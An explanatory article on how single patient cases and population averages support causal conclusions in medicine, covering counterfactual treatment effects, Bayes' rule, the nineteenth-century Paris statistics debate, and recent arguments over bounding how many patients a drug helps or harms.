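# Single Cases and Population Averages in Medical and Scientific Reasoning

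## Cases, averages and Bayes' rule

Doctors and scientists learn from both single cases and population averages. A single case is what happened to one person, such as a patient who took a drug and then recovered or developed a rash. A population average summarises what happened to many people, such as the recovery rates in a trial where 70% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recovered. The two kinds of evidence often seem to conflict, and doctors, statisticians and philosophers have argued for nearly two centuries about what conclusions each can support.

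Suppose a woman with pneumonia starts a new drug on Monday and is well by Friday. Her doctor may want to know whether the drug caused her recovery, whether it will help her if she falls ill again or help the next pneumonia patient, and whether it works in general, so that a hospital should stock it. These questions can have different answers, but people easily treat an answer to one as an answer to another ("it worked for her, so it works").

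Suppose that of 100 patients like her, 60 would recover within the week without the drug and 70 would recover with it, and that the drug never prevents a recovery. The drug works in general, since it adds ten recoveries per hundred patients. But 60 of the 70 people who recover on it would have recovered anyway, so if we pick one of the 70 at random, the chance that the drug caused the recovery is one in seven. A doctor who tells this woman that the drug cured her is therefore probably wrong, even though the doctor would be right to tell colleagues that it works.

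The reverse can happen too. A drug might cure the few patients who carry one unusual infection and do nothing for anyone else. It would then have caused those patients' recoveries, but a trial in ordinary pneumonia patients might barely detect the effect. Prediction also requires a reason to think that the next patient, or the same patient next year, resembles the people the evidence came from.

### Treatment effects and the missing comparison

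*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains the meaning of "cause" with a patient whose symptoms have gone after a treatment. The treatment caused the remission if the disease would have persisted in the same person, at the same time, without it. The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to a person under the treatment they did not receive.

Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment, and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it. The individual treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If recovery counts as 1 and continued illness as 0, the effect is 1 for someone the treatment cures, −1 for someone it keeps ill, and 0 for someone whose outcome is the same either way.

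Nobody can observe this difference. The woman with pneumonia took the drug, so her notes record Y(1) but not Y(0). *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls this by its usual name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and credits it to Holland and Rubin. Watching her more closely would not reveal Y(0), though knowing the natural history of her disease (its usual course without treatment) can allow a decent guess.

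The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone in a population and treating no one. In symbols it is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over the population. Researchers can estimate it without seeing both outcomes for the same person, because the mean of a set of differences equals the difference between the two means. They can estimate the mean of Y(1) from some people and the mean of Y(0) from others, as long as both groups represent the same population.

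A randomised trial tries to meet that last condition by assigning treatment by chance. As *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* explains, randomisation makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in features that nobody has measured. But it gives a clean estimate of the average effect only in a "perfect" trial, where everybody keeps to the assigned treatment, the blinding holds and nobody drops out. *Threshold‐crossing* adds that the groups match "at least under repeated sampling", so the groups in any one trial may still differ by chance.

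A trial can establish a treatment's average effect without establishing how many people it helps. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) compares the average treatment effect with the "probability of necessity and sufficiency", which is the chance that a randomly chosen person would have the outcome with the treatment but not without it. In the pneumonia example both are 10%, but only because the example assumes that the drug never prevents a recovery. Without that assumption, the trial's recovery rates of 70% and 60% are not enough to determine how many people the drug cures, because that number depends on what would happen to the same person with and without the drug. The same average could arise if the drug cured a few people and harmed none, or if it cured more people but prevented recovery in others.

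### Why trials rank above case reports

A case report is a published description of what happened to one patient. *Singularities and Universals* (Galli and Meleti, 2025) describes it as a short narrative that runs from the patient's history through examination and treatment to the outcome, typically with no statistics beyond a timeline. Doctors write one when something has surprised them, which makes case reports useful for spotting what is new. The first papers on AIDS in 1981, SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in 2019 were all case reports, since nothing else existed yet.

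Evidence-based medicine, the movement that since the 1990s has pressed doctors to base their decisions on systematic research, puts case reports at or near the bottom of its ranking of evidence and randomised trials near the top. One common grading scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). As *Incidence and mortality of acute aflatoxicosis* summarises it, evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies at "low". Assessors then lower the rating for faults such as small samples or inconsistent results, and can raise it for a very large effect or a clear relation between dose and response.

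Most of the reasons case reports rank low follow from the definitions above. A case report gives Y(1) for one person and no direct evidence about Y(0). The patient may have recovered anyway, as most people do, or because of something else they took that week. Readers also can't tell how many similar patients took the same drug and stayed ill, because doctors seldom write up unremarkable cases and journals seldom publish them. Even if the drug did cure this patient, one person's effect is not enough to infer the population mean effect.

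These are strong objections to using a case report to show that a treatment works in general, the kind of claim the ranking is mainly for. They may not be as strong against the claim that a particular drug caused a particular patient's rash, and defenders of case reports have emphasized this difference.

### Bayes' rule

Often a doctor has a figure for a group and a fact about one member of it, and has to put them together. Bayes' rule gives the way to do it. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false (so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4):

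posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

The standard example is breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women who come for screening have breast cancer. This is the base rate, the proportion of a population that has a given condition. The mammogram detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6% of women without breast cancer. If one woman gets a positive result, how likely is she to have cancer?

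Her prior odds are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 9.6%, or about 8.3. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of about 8.3 to 99, which is a probability of about 7.8%. Many people expect something closer to 80%, because they read "the test detects 80% of cancers" as "80% of positive results are cancers".

Counting women makes it easier to see where the answer comes from. With 10,000 women, and rounding to whole numbers:

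| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,030 women with a positive result, 80 have cancer. False positives far outnumber true ones because there are 99 healthy women for every woman with cancer. When researchers gave medical students a problem of this kind, 6% solved it when the figures were percentages and 42% solved it when they were counts of people.

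The positive result has raised the probability from 1% to nearly 8%, which is reason enough for a further test. But the probability after a test depends on the probability before it. For a woman whose risk was 10% before the mammogram, say because she had noticed a lump, the same result gives odds of about 8.3 to 9, or a probability of 48%, assuming the test performs equally well in women like her. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which group supplies the starting figure, and the difficulty of choosing that group is known as the problem of the reference class.

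The rule applies to recoveries as well as to tests. If 60% of patients like the woman with pneumonia recover without treatment, her recovery is only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times more probable if the drug cures everyone than if it does nothing, so it is weak evidence that the drug works. If almost nobody recovered without treatment, the same recovery would be very strong evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the background rate, which is how often an outcome occurs without the treatment, and that rate cannot be learned from her own case notes.

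### The dispute in nineteenth-century Paris

Doctors argued about group figures and single patients long before most of this vocabulary existed. In the 1820s the Paris physician François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs and that the cure was to draw blood, usually with leeches. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833 alone. *The bloodletting controversy* (Morabia, 2004) describes how another Paris physician, Pierre Louis, set out to check the practice by counting.

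Louis grouped the records of 77 previously healthy pneumonia patients by when they were first bled. Forty-one were first bled in the first four days of the illness, and the other 36 between the fifth and ninth days. The early group's illness was about three days shorter on average. But 44% of the early group died, compared with 25% of the late group, a result Louis called "startling and apparently absurd".

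Louis knew of some weaknesses in his comparison. The group bled on the first day had nearly twice as many patients over fifty as the group bled later. Patients in the late group might also have survived the worst of the disease before anyone bled them, so Louis compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference. A larger weakness was that he had no group of patients who were never bled, so his figures are evidence about when to bleed, but only indirect evidence about whether to bleed at all. Morabia's reanalysis also finds that the early group did worse, with a p-value of 0.07, which means that if timing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about seven times in a hundred. Louis thought bleeding was of limited use, but that doctors should keep it for severe inflammations of important organs.

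Louis called his approach the "numerical method". Murphy (1981), in *Medical Knowledge and Statistical Methods in Early Nineteenth-Century France*, describes it as no more than stating successes or failures as a proportion of all the patients treated. Louis's argument for it still has force. In passages that the James Lind Library reprints in translation, he imagines an epidemic in which five hundred of the sick, "taken indiscriminately", get one treatment and five hundred others get another. Critics had objected that no two patients are alike. Louis answered that this was the reason to count, because nobody can assess each case exactly and the errors have to be left to cancel between the groups. Morabia points out that Louis could have relied on this only if patients had been assigned by chance, and even then only for errors in how the groups were made up. Mistakes in classifying patients'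 treatments or outcomes would remain.

Opposition was strong. In 1835 the physician François Double, reporting to the Academy of Sciences on operations for bladder stone, complained that statistics requires stripping a man of his individuality and treating him as a fraction of the species, while a doctor always treats one man, with all his peculiarities. Two years later the Academy of Medicine took up the subject, after a report claiming that purging worked better than bleeding for typhoid fever. On 25 April 1837 Benigno Risueño d'Amador, a physician of the Montpellier school, read the Academy his *Mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités appliqué à la médecine*, and the debate lasted until July.

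D'Amador's central charge was that the counters aimed, in Murphy's translation, "not to heal a particular patient, but to heal the most possible" out of a given number, which he called "essentially anti-medical". Tröhler (2020), in *The French road to Gavarret's clinical application of probabilistic thinking Part 2*, records two of his other complaints: that medicine would become a lottery, and that if doctors followed the treatment that suited the majority, nobody could say what would happen to the minority. D'Amador wanted doctors to reason from the similarity between one case and another, and to rely on their trained instinct for the last step.

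The worry about the minority is legitimate, but it doesn't help a doctor unless those patients can be identified beforehand. If they can't, refusing the treatment with the better record lowers every patient's chances, as far as anyone can tell. D'Amador also trusted single cases more than his demand for certainty should have allowed. He granted that vaccination had saved certain individuals from smallpox, but doubted that it had lowered the national death rate, because he believed that other causes of death would take the place of smallpox. He did not explain how he knew that vaccination had saved those individuals.

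The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who had sat on the 1835 commission, replied in a book published later in 1837. He argued that if a medicine has succeeded in a very large number of similar cases and failed in comparatively few, it will very probably succeed in a new one. In an 1840 textbook, his student Jules Gavarret argued that a difference between two treatments should count only if it exceeded a limit calculated from the number of observations. He asked for 300 patients in each group, or at least 200. Louis's groups of 41 and 36 were far too small by that standard. Few French doctors took notice. Most of the profession compromised, welcoming statistics in public health but distrusting them in the treatment of individual patients.

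The physiologist Claude Bernard made a famous attack on averages in *An Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine* (1865). He wrote that a man's average pulse over a day is a wrong number, because the pulse rises with digestion and falls with fasting, and the average hides that pattern. Similarly, analysing a mixture of all the urine he passes in twenty-four hours describes a urine that does not exist. One physiologist had gone further and collected urine from a railway station urinal used by people of all nations, believing that he could present an analysis of "average European urine". Bernard argued that a doctor who averages the symptoms of many patients likewise gets "a description that will never be matched in nature".

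Bernard objected to such ratios because he held that the same conditions always produce the same result. If two patients fared differently, something about them must have differed. When experimenters disagreed over whether the anterior roots of the spinal nerves were sensitive, Bernard thought it would be ridiculous to report them as sensitive 25 times in 100. He looked for the conditions that made the difference and found them. He also criticized a surgeon who calculated that two in five of his patients died after an operation for stone. Bernard said the ratio meant "literally nothing scientifically", because the surgeon could not use it to predict whether the next patient would live. He thought the surgeon ought to study the deaths, find their cause and remove it.

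This is hard to fault as a programme for research, and it worked for the spinal roots, but it is incomplete as advice to the surgeon. Until somebody finds the cause of the deaths, a patient deciding on the operation would want to know that two in five die, and Bernard accepted this when he wrote that statistics may guide a prognosis. The urine example is also a narrower objection than it seems. It shows that an average can describe nobody, but Louis was comparing two averages to see which group fared better, and such a comparison can be sound even if no patient in either group resembles the mean.

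Bernard insisted on comparisons of that kind. Morabia (2007), in *Claude Bernard, statistics, and comparative trials*, argues that Bernard has been misread as an enemy of medical statistics, since he saw statistics as a stage medicine had to pass through between intuition and exact knowledge. Bernard's text supports this reading. He rejected doctors' appeals to "medical tact", which had been d'Amador's last resort. He wanted to ask physicians who boasted of their cures "whether they have tried doing nothing", because otherwise they could not know whether patients had recovered because of the remedy or naturally. His example was bleeding for pneumonia, which he said comparative experiment had shown to be an illusion. Morabia takes this as a reference to Louis, although Bernard's footnote cites an 1863 report to the Academy of Medicine.

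## What an average effect can hide

A fair comparison of the kind Bernard wanted gives a treatment's average effect. It doesn't show how the effect varies between patients, because we see each patient's outcome either with the treatment or without it, but not both.

### How many patients a drug could help or harm

Suppose that in a large, well-run trial, 50% of patients given a drug recover, compared with 30% of those given a placebo. The average treatment effect is 20 percentage points. The drug may help 20% of patients and make no difference to the rest, but the same figures could come from a drug that helps 50% of patients and harms 30%.

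To see why, sort the patients into four types by what would happen to each of them with the drug and without it:

| Type of patient | With the drug | Without it | Share if the drug harms nobody | Share if it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | recovers | stays ill | 20% | 50% |
| Harmed | stays ill | recovers | 0% | 30% |
| Recovers either way | recovers | recovers | 30% | 0% |
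| Stays ill either way | stays ill | stays ill | 50% | 20% |

Both columns of shares give 50% recovery on the drug and 30% on the placebo, so the trial cannot tell them apart.

The limits follow from subtraction. Let h be the share of patients the drug harms. The 30% who recover on the placebo are the patients the drug harms plus those who recover either way, so 30% − h recover either way. The 50% who recover on the drug are the patients it helps plus those who recover either way, so it helps 50% − (30% − h), or 20% + h. The remaining 50% − h stay ill either way. No share can be negative, so h can't exceed 30%. The drug therefore harms between 0% and 30% of patients and helps between 20% and 50%, and any increase in the share harmed requires an equal increase in the share helped.

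If p₁ is the recovery rate with the drug and p₀ the rate without it, the general rule is:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The share harmed is the share helped minus the average effect, p₁ − p₀.

A bigger trial would measure the 50% and the 30% more precisely, but this range would be just as wide even if both figures were exact. As Wu and Wang (2026) describe in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, randomisation identifies the distribution of outcomes under each option, but not how a person's outcome under one option relates to their outcome under the other.

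Researchers have to fill this gap with an assumption. If they assume that the drug never harms anyone, it helps 20% of patients. If they assume that a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are independent, it helps 35% (50% × 70%) and harms 15%. Wu and Wang report that a positive association between the two outcomes is often a reasonable assumption, since patients in better health tend to do better with or without treatment. That would put the harmed share between 0% and 15%. The assumption could fail for a risky operation that saves severely ill patients but endangers mildly ill ones, and researchers can't check it with the trial's data.

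Sometimes trial data alone can show what share of patients a drug helps and what share it harms. If nobody recovers without the drug, the drug can't prevent a recovery, and the share it helps is the recovery rate on the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that trial data alone determine these shares only in cases like this, where the outcome is certain under at least one of the options.

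Measuring the right trait can also help. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the example in half. Among those who test positive, 80% recover on the drug and 10% on the placebo. Among those who test negative, 20% recover on the drug and 50% on the placebo. The overall recovery rates are still 50% on the drug and 30% on the placebo. But the drug lowers recovery by 30 points in the negative half, so it must harm at least 30% of those patients, or 15% of all patients. Without the blood test, the same trial results were compatible with the drug harming no one.

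### Effects on a scale

Recovery is all or nothing. Many outcomes, such as blood pressure, lie on a scale, and for these the question is how widely individual treatment effects vary around their average. Kravitz, Duan and Braslow (2004), in *Evidence-based medicine, heterogeneity of treatment effects, and the trouble with averages*, warned that a trial's average can conceal large gains for some patients, small gains for many others and damage to a few. A short formula gives the spread of individual effects:

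SD of individual effects = √2 × SD × √(1 − ρ)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. On the right-hand side, it refers to the outcome itself and is assumed to be the same with and without treatment. ρ (rho) is the correlation between a person's outcome with the treatment and the same person's outcome without it. If ρ is 1, the treatment shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount. If ρ is 0, a person's outcome without treatment does not help predict their outcome with it.

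The formula comes from the rule for the variance (the standard deviation squared) of a difference. The variance of the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), is SD² + SD² − 2ρSD² = 2SD²(1 − ρ), and taking the square root gives the formula.

Take a drug that lowers blood pressure by 5 points on average, in patients whose blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points. If individual effects follow a bell curve, the possibilities include these:

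| ρ | SD of individual effects | Patients whose blood pressure the drug raises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 0 | 14.1 | 36% |

A trial with separate groups would look the same in every row. It gives the average effect and the standard deviation in each group, but calculating ρ requires pairs of outcomes from the same people, and each person in the trial has only one. The formula therefore shows how much treatment effects could vary around an average. Finding out how much they actually vary in real treatments requires other evidence.

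### Adding a survey to a trial

In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl begin with a trial in which 10% of patients die on a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might have no effect on anyone, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl think that researchers can often learn more about individual effects than a trial alone allows.

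Now suppose researchers also survey people who were free to take or refuse the drug, and find that all of them survived. Since people died only when the drug was assigned at random, taking it must affect whether some people survive. The survey adds this information because people did not choose at random, which normally makes such data untrustworthy.

Mueller and Pearl's main example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. In a later survey, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they take it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't. From these figures, Mueller and Pearl calculate that the drug saves 28% of women and harms none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

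They get these results from general bounds, but subtraction is enough to check them. Consider the trial's men who got the drug. About 70% of them would have chosen it anyway, and the survey puts survival among such men at 70%. They account for 49% of the whole group (0.7 × 0.7), which is every survivor. So none of the men who would have avoided the drug survived on it. In the survey, though, 70% of the men who avoided the drug survived. The drug therefore kills 70% of this 30% of men, or 21% of all men. Repeating the subtraction for the other groups gives:

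| | Share of that sex | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The calculation yields exact shares here instead of a range because every row contains a 0% or a 100%. Mueller and Pearl chose the numbers to do this and say that real data usually won't. The men's figures are also at the limit of what is possible. If survival among the men who chose the drug had been 71% instead of 70%, the survey would have contradicted the trial. The men would also have to be unusually good at choosing for themselves, since none who took the drug would have survived without it and none who avoided it would have survived with it.

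The method also requires that the survey and the trial cover the same population, and that a person responds to the drug in the same way whether a doctor assigned it or the person chose it. Mueller and Pearl concede that clinical experts rarely rely on these assumptions, because taking part in a trial creates hopes and fears that can affect the outcome, and because trials recruit patients by strict health criteria. But if the assumptions hold, the arithmetic is sound, and two groups with the same average effect can differ greatly in how many people the drug kills.

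### Whether the decision needs these numbers

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has serious cause for concern. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn think this is bad advice. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), they call the whole approach "dangerously misguided" and say that nobody should use it in practice.

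They argue that a decision needs only the probability of each outcome under each option. A man who knows nothing else about himself has a 49% chance of surviving if he takes the drug and a 21% chance if he doesn't. So he should take it, and a woman with the same two probabilities should too. Splitting the 49% into men whom the drug saved and men who would have lived anyway doesn't change his chance of being alive next year.

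Dawid and Senn are right about the trial with 10% deaths in each group, at least for patients who care only about what happens to them. Mueller and Pearl suppose that the drug also relieves pain. They say that if it saves some people and kills others, it will scare away patients who don't urgently need the relief, and attract patients in unbearable pain who will risk death for a chance of recovery. But a patient has a 10% chance of dying with or without the drug, whether it has no effect on survival or saves some people and kills others. Anyone it scares away gives up the pain relief and is no safer.

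The share of patients a drug harms matters for research. If the drug is useless against the disease, using a test to choose who gets it cannot lower the 10% death rate. If it saves 10% and kills 10%, a test that distinguished these two groups could prevent every death. Mueller and Pearl make this point about the men in their main example, whose survival could rise to 70% if a marker identified those the drug would kill.

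In that example such a marker exists, because the men's choices separate them perfectly. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that a doctor should treat a patient's intention as a relevant fact, like age or a test result. The average effect of the drug is +70 points among men who would choose it and −70 points among men who would avoid it. A doctor who knows this should ask each man what he would prefer and follow his choice. This approach compares ordinary averages within two groups and doesn't require estimating how many men belong to each of the four types.

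This became a central point in an exchange about "harm" in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. Mueller and Pearl replied to Sarvet and Stensrud that some harms can't be expressed without counterfactuals. In their *Rejoinder to “Perspectives on ‘harm’ in personalized medicine”* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud used the men's data again to compare when each approach detects harm. They found that the bounds prove harm to some people in exactly those cases where the average effect is negative among those who would choose the drug or among those who would avoid it. So Mueller and Pearl were right that the trial alone missed something important, but the survey supplied the missing information, and it is just as useful to someone who works only with averages.

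### If causing harm is worse than failing to help

Some decision-makers may believe that killing a patient with a drug is worse than letting a patient die for lack of it, as the maxim "first, do no harm" suggests. For them, the share of patients harmed matters even when nobody can identify those patients. They might use the drug only if it helps more than, say, twice as many people as it harms.

In the example with 50% and 30% recovery, the helped share is 20% + h, so this rule recommends the drug if 20% + h is greater than 2h, that is, if h is below 20%. The trial results are consistent with any h up to 30%, so they don't show whether the drug meets this condition. If each harm counted only one and a half times as much as a benefit, the limit would be 40%, and the trial results would be enough to justify the drug.

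Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that medical ethics uses the counterfactual definition of harm, under which a doctor harms a patient who would have done better on the other treatment. Doctors often choose between two accepted treatments with equal average results. Some patients would have done better on the treatment they didn't get, so by this definition the doctor harmed them, yet no one would say the doctor fell below the standard of care. Sarvet and Stensrud instead propose an "interventionist" definition, under which a doctor harms a patient by giving a treatment with a worse expected outcome than the alternative, given the relevant facts known about that patient.

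The example is convincing for a choice between two active treatments, where neither option clearly counts as doing nothing. It is less convincing when the alternative is to leave a healthy person alone. Many people would see a death caused by a vaccine as worse than a death from the disease it prevents, and expected outcomes alone don't capture that difference.

A person who weighs harms more heavily still needs to know how many there are. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2026) show that trial data can fully evaluate a score only if it is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on only one of the possible outcomes. An extra penalty for patients who would live without the drug and die with it depends on both outcomes, so it is not additive. They also prove that when there are only two options, such as treating or not treating, every additive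 score leads to the same decisions as some ordinary score that ignores counterfactual outcomes. For such a choice, trial data can give only a range of values for any score that might lead to different decisions, unless further assumptions are made. With three or more options, additive scores can lead to decisions that no ordinary score would.

### Can such preferences be consistent?

Another objection is that counting harms can produce rankings that go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

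| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

In one ranking of outcomes, death is the worst, followed by extensive resistance, multiple resistance, latent infection, cure with side effects and cure without them. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics give between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients a better result and the rest a worse one. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, but no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6. Someone who always switches to the option that helps at least as many people as it harms could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics,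 then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

The circle arises because the count gives every improvement the same weight, so avoiding death counts no more than avoiding nausea. It can't arise if the only outcomes are life and death. Sawant and Stensrud would give each outcome a value and choose the treatment with the highest expected value, which always yields a consistent order. But the values are still hard to choose. With one reasonable-looking set, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last, and another set reverses the order.

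Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend counterfactual preferences against the charge of inconsistency. The usual standard for consistency is a set of axioms by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, one of which rules out circular preferences. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences about harm can satisfy all of these axioms if people rank whole situations, including what would have happened under the other options. On this view, taking strong antibiotics when the alternative was no treatment is a different situation from taking them when the alternative was weak antibiotics, so the three comparisons don't form a circle.

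A patient with all three treatments available still has to pick one. Koch and colleagues recommend scoring all of them together, which produces a consistent order. But they acknowledge that the order of two treatments can then depend on which third treatment is included. A doctor might reasonably find it odd if the choice between strong antibiotics and no treatment depended on whether weak antibiotics were also in the comparison.

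They also answer an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, a game of Russian roulette in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. Suppose that a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as one saved by choosing the riskier gun, and that the two guns' outcomes are independent. The probability that the safer gun saves someone the riskier gun would have killed is 1/6 × 6/7, or 6/42, and the probability of the reverse is 1/7 × 5/6, or 5/42. Halving 6/42 gives 3/42, which is less than 5/42, so the more dangerous gun scores higher.

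Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers make sense for a judge deciding whether to set cash bail. Suppose that 86% of defendants avoid rearrest with bail and 83% without it. A judge might still prefer release without bail, because bail is coercive and its harms deserve extra weight. This is a fair defence of the judge, but the decision doesn't require counterfactuals. As Koch and colleagues note, an ordinary score that subtracts a fixed penalty for imposing bail can also favour release. They prove that giving extra weight to harm is not irrational in itself, and they leave decision-makers to choose whether to do so.

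### When a range is enough

Dawid and Senn also object that the share harmed is almost never known exactly. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that a decision may not require an exact figure. They consider a rule that counts each harm as heavily as three benefits. If 49% of trial patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, this rule recommends treatment when the drug harms fewer than 14% of patients, so an upper limit below 14% is enough. Dawid and Senn used an invented dataset to show that the share harmed remains uncertain even with a survey, but Watson and Beckers calculate that the range from those data is narrow enough for the rule to recommend treatment.

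In another invented example with the same trial results, the trial alone is consistent with harm to up to 21% of patients. Adding a survey lowers the limit to 16%, which is still too high for the rule to recommend treatment. Watson and Beckers then assume that the drug never lowers any patient's chance of recovery. This lowers the limit to 11.5%, and the rule recommends treatment. That recommendation depends on the assumption, which the data can contradict but can't prove, and someone worried about hidden harm may not accept it.

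Under the counterfactual definition of harm, a drug can harm some patients without lowering anyone's chance of recovery. Dividing patients into four types assumes that each person's outcome with and without the drug is already fixed. Watson and Beckers allow for real chance, so two identical patients could fare differently on the same treatment. Suppose that every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a pill. If the two outcomes are independent for each patient, 25% of patients would recover without the pill and stay ill with it, so they count as harmed. Another 25% would stay ill without the pill and recover with it, so they count as helped.

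Few people would call a pill like this dangerous. Watson and Beckers accept that a rule that counts each harm three times becomes stricter than intended when outcomes involve chance. They suggest setting the weight by comparing it with the "harm" that a completely ineffective treatment would produce.

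## How much patients differ in their response

A trial's results may be consistent with a drug helping some patients and harming others, but that is not evidence that it does. Many doctors and researchers still assume such variation because they have seen some patients improve on a drug while others stayed ill.

### The trouble with "responders"

Trial reports often call patients who improve on a drug "responders" and the rest "non-responders". Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, argues that using these labels means assuming that a difference in outcomes reflects a difference between patients. Researchers then look for the gene or trait that makes someone a responder without first checking whether patients differ in how they respond to the drug.

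One of his examples is a trial of paracetamol for tension headache. After two hours, 60% of the people who took paracetamol are pain-free, compared with 50% of those who took a placebo. The "number needed to treat" is the number of patients a doctor must treat to get one extra good outcome. Here it is 1 divided by the difference between the two rates, 0.10, which gives 10.

A trial in which each person treats a single headache cannot show whether paracetamol works for only one person in ten. The results would be 60% and 50% if the drug cured the same tenth of people every time they had a headache and never helped anyone else, but also if it worked for everybody on one headache in ten. The difference matters a great deal for research, because a genetic test might identify the people who respond in the first case, while in the second there is no separate group to identify. In a later lecture,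 Senn (2019) showed that a leading evidence-based medicine organisation had mistaken this kind of difference for the share of people who benefit. A review of 23 studies had found that 59% and 49% of people had little or no headache, and the organisation stated that 10% benefited.

In another example, one ulcer treatment healed 96% of patients in a trial and a rival treatment healed 92%. A later article reported that only 1 in 25 patients would benefit from the first treatment. But that figure comes from the 4-point gap between the two treatments, so it reveals little about how many patients would have stayed ill with no treatment.

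To tell a stable trait from luck, researchers need to treat the same person more than once. Senn describes a trial in which 71 patients each took two doses of a drug:

| | Responded to the lower dose | Did not respond to the lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to the higher dose | 20 | 14 |
| Did not respond to the higher dose | 8 | 29 |

The eight patients who responded only to the lower dose are puzzling, because a drug that works at a low dose should normally work at a higher one too. Senn attributes their results to variation in a patient's response from one occasion to the next. If chance can produce eight patients who seem to need less of the drug, it can also produce some of the 14 who seem to need more. Senn suspects that if the trial had compared two different drugs, researchers would have read the same table as proof that some patients do better on one drug and some on the other.

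But the table also shows some consistency in patients' responses to the two doses. If the two results for each patient were unrelated, about 13 patients would have responded to both doses (34 × 28 ÷ 71); in fact, 20 did. These patients may have had a lasting sensitivity to the drug, or they may have had a milder illness and would have done well on anything. Telling these explanations apart requires repeatedly comparing the drug with a placebo in the same patients, as N-of-1 trials do.

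Cut-offs make the problem worse. Senn mentions a rule that classes a person with multiple sclerosis as a non-responder if they relapse 364 days after treatment, but as a responder if they relapse a day later. Measuring change from the start of a trial is also unreliable. A trial that admits only people with high blood pressure readings will include some whose reading was unusually high that day, and their next reading will tend to be lower whatever they take.

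Senn accepts that effects can vary. He objects that researchers studying chronic conditions such as asthma and migraine assume stable differences in how patients respond, which nobody has shown. He exempts research, mostly in cancer, that defines a group of patients in advance by a known defect in their tumours and then tests whether a drug works better in that group.

### Comparing the spread of outcomes

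Most trials treat each patient once, so researchers have looked for signs of variation in response in existing data. One method compares the spread of outcomes in the treated and placebo groups. If a drug lowers everybody's depression score by two points, the spread stays the same. If it lowers some scores by ten points and leaves others alone, the spread will often increase. The variability ratio is the standard deviation of outcomes in the treated group divided by that in the placebo group. A ratio above 1 suggests that the drug affects some patients more than others.

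*Evaluation of differences in individual treatment response in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Winkelbeiner, Leucht and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to antipsychotic drugs. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* (Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan, 2020) and *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) then applied it to antidepressants.

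| Analysis | Drugs | Trials | Patients | Variability ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winkelbeiner and colleagues | Antipsychotics | 52 | 15,360 | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) |
| Munkholm and colleagues, final scores | Antidepressants | 222 | 61,144 in both analyses | 0.98 (0.96 to 1.00) |
| Munkholm and colleagues, change in scores | Antidepressants | | | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.02) |
| Volkmann and colleagues | Antidepressants | 169 | 58,687 | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.02) |

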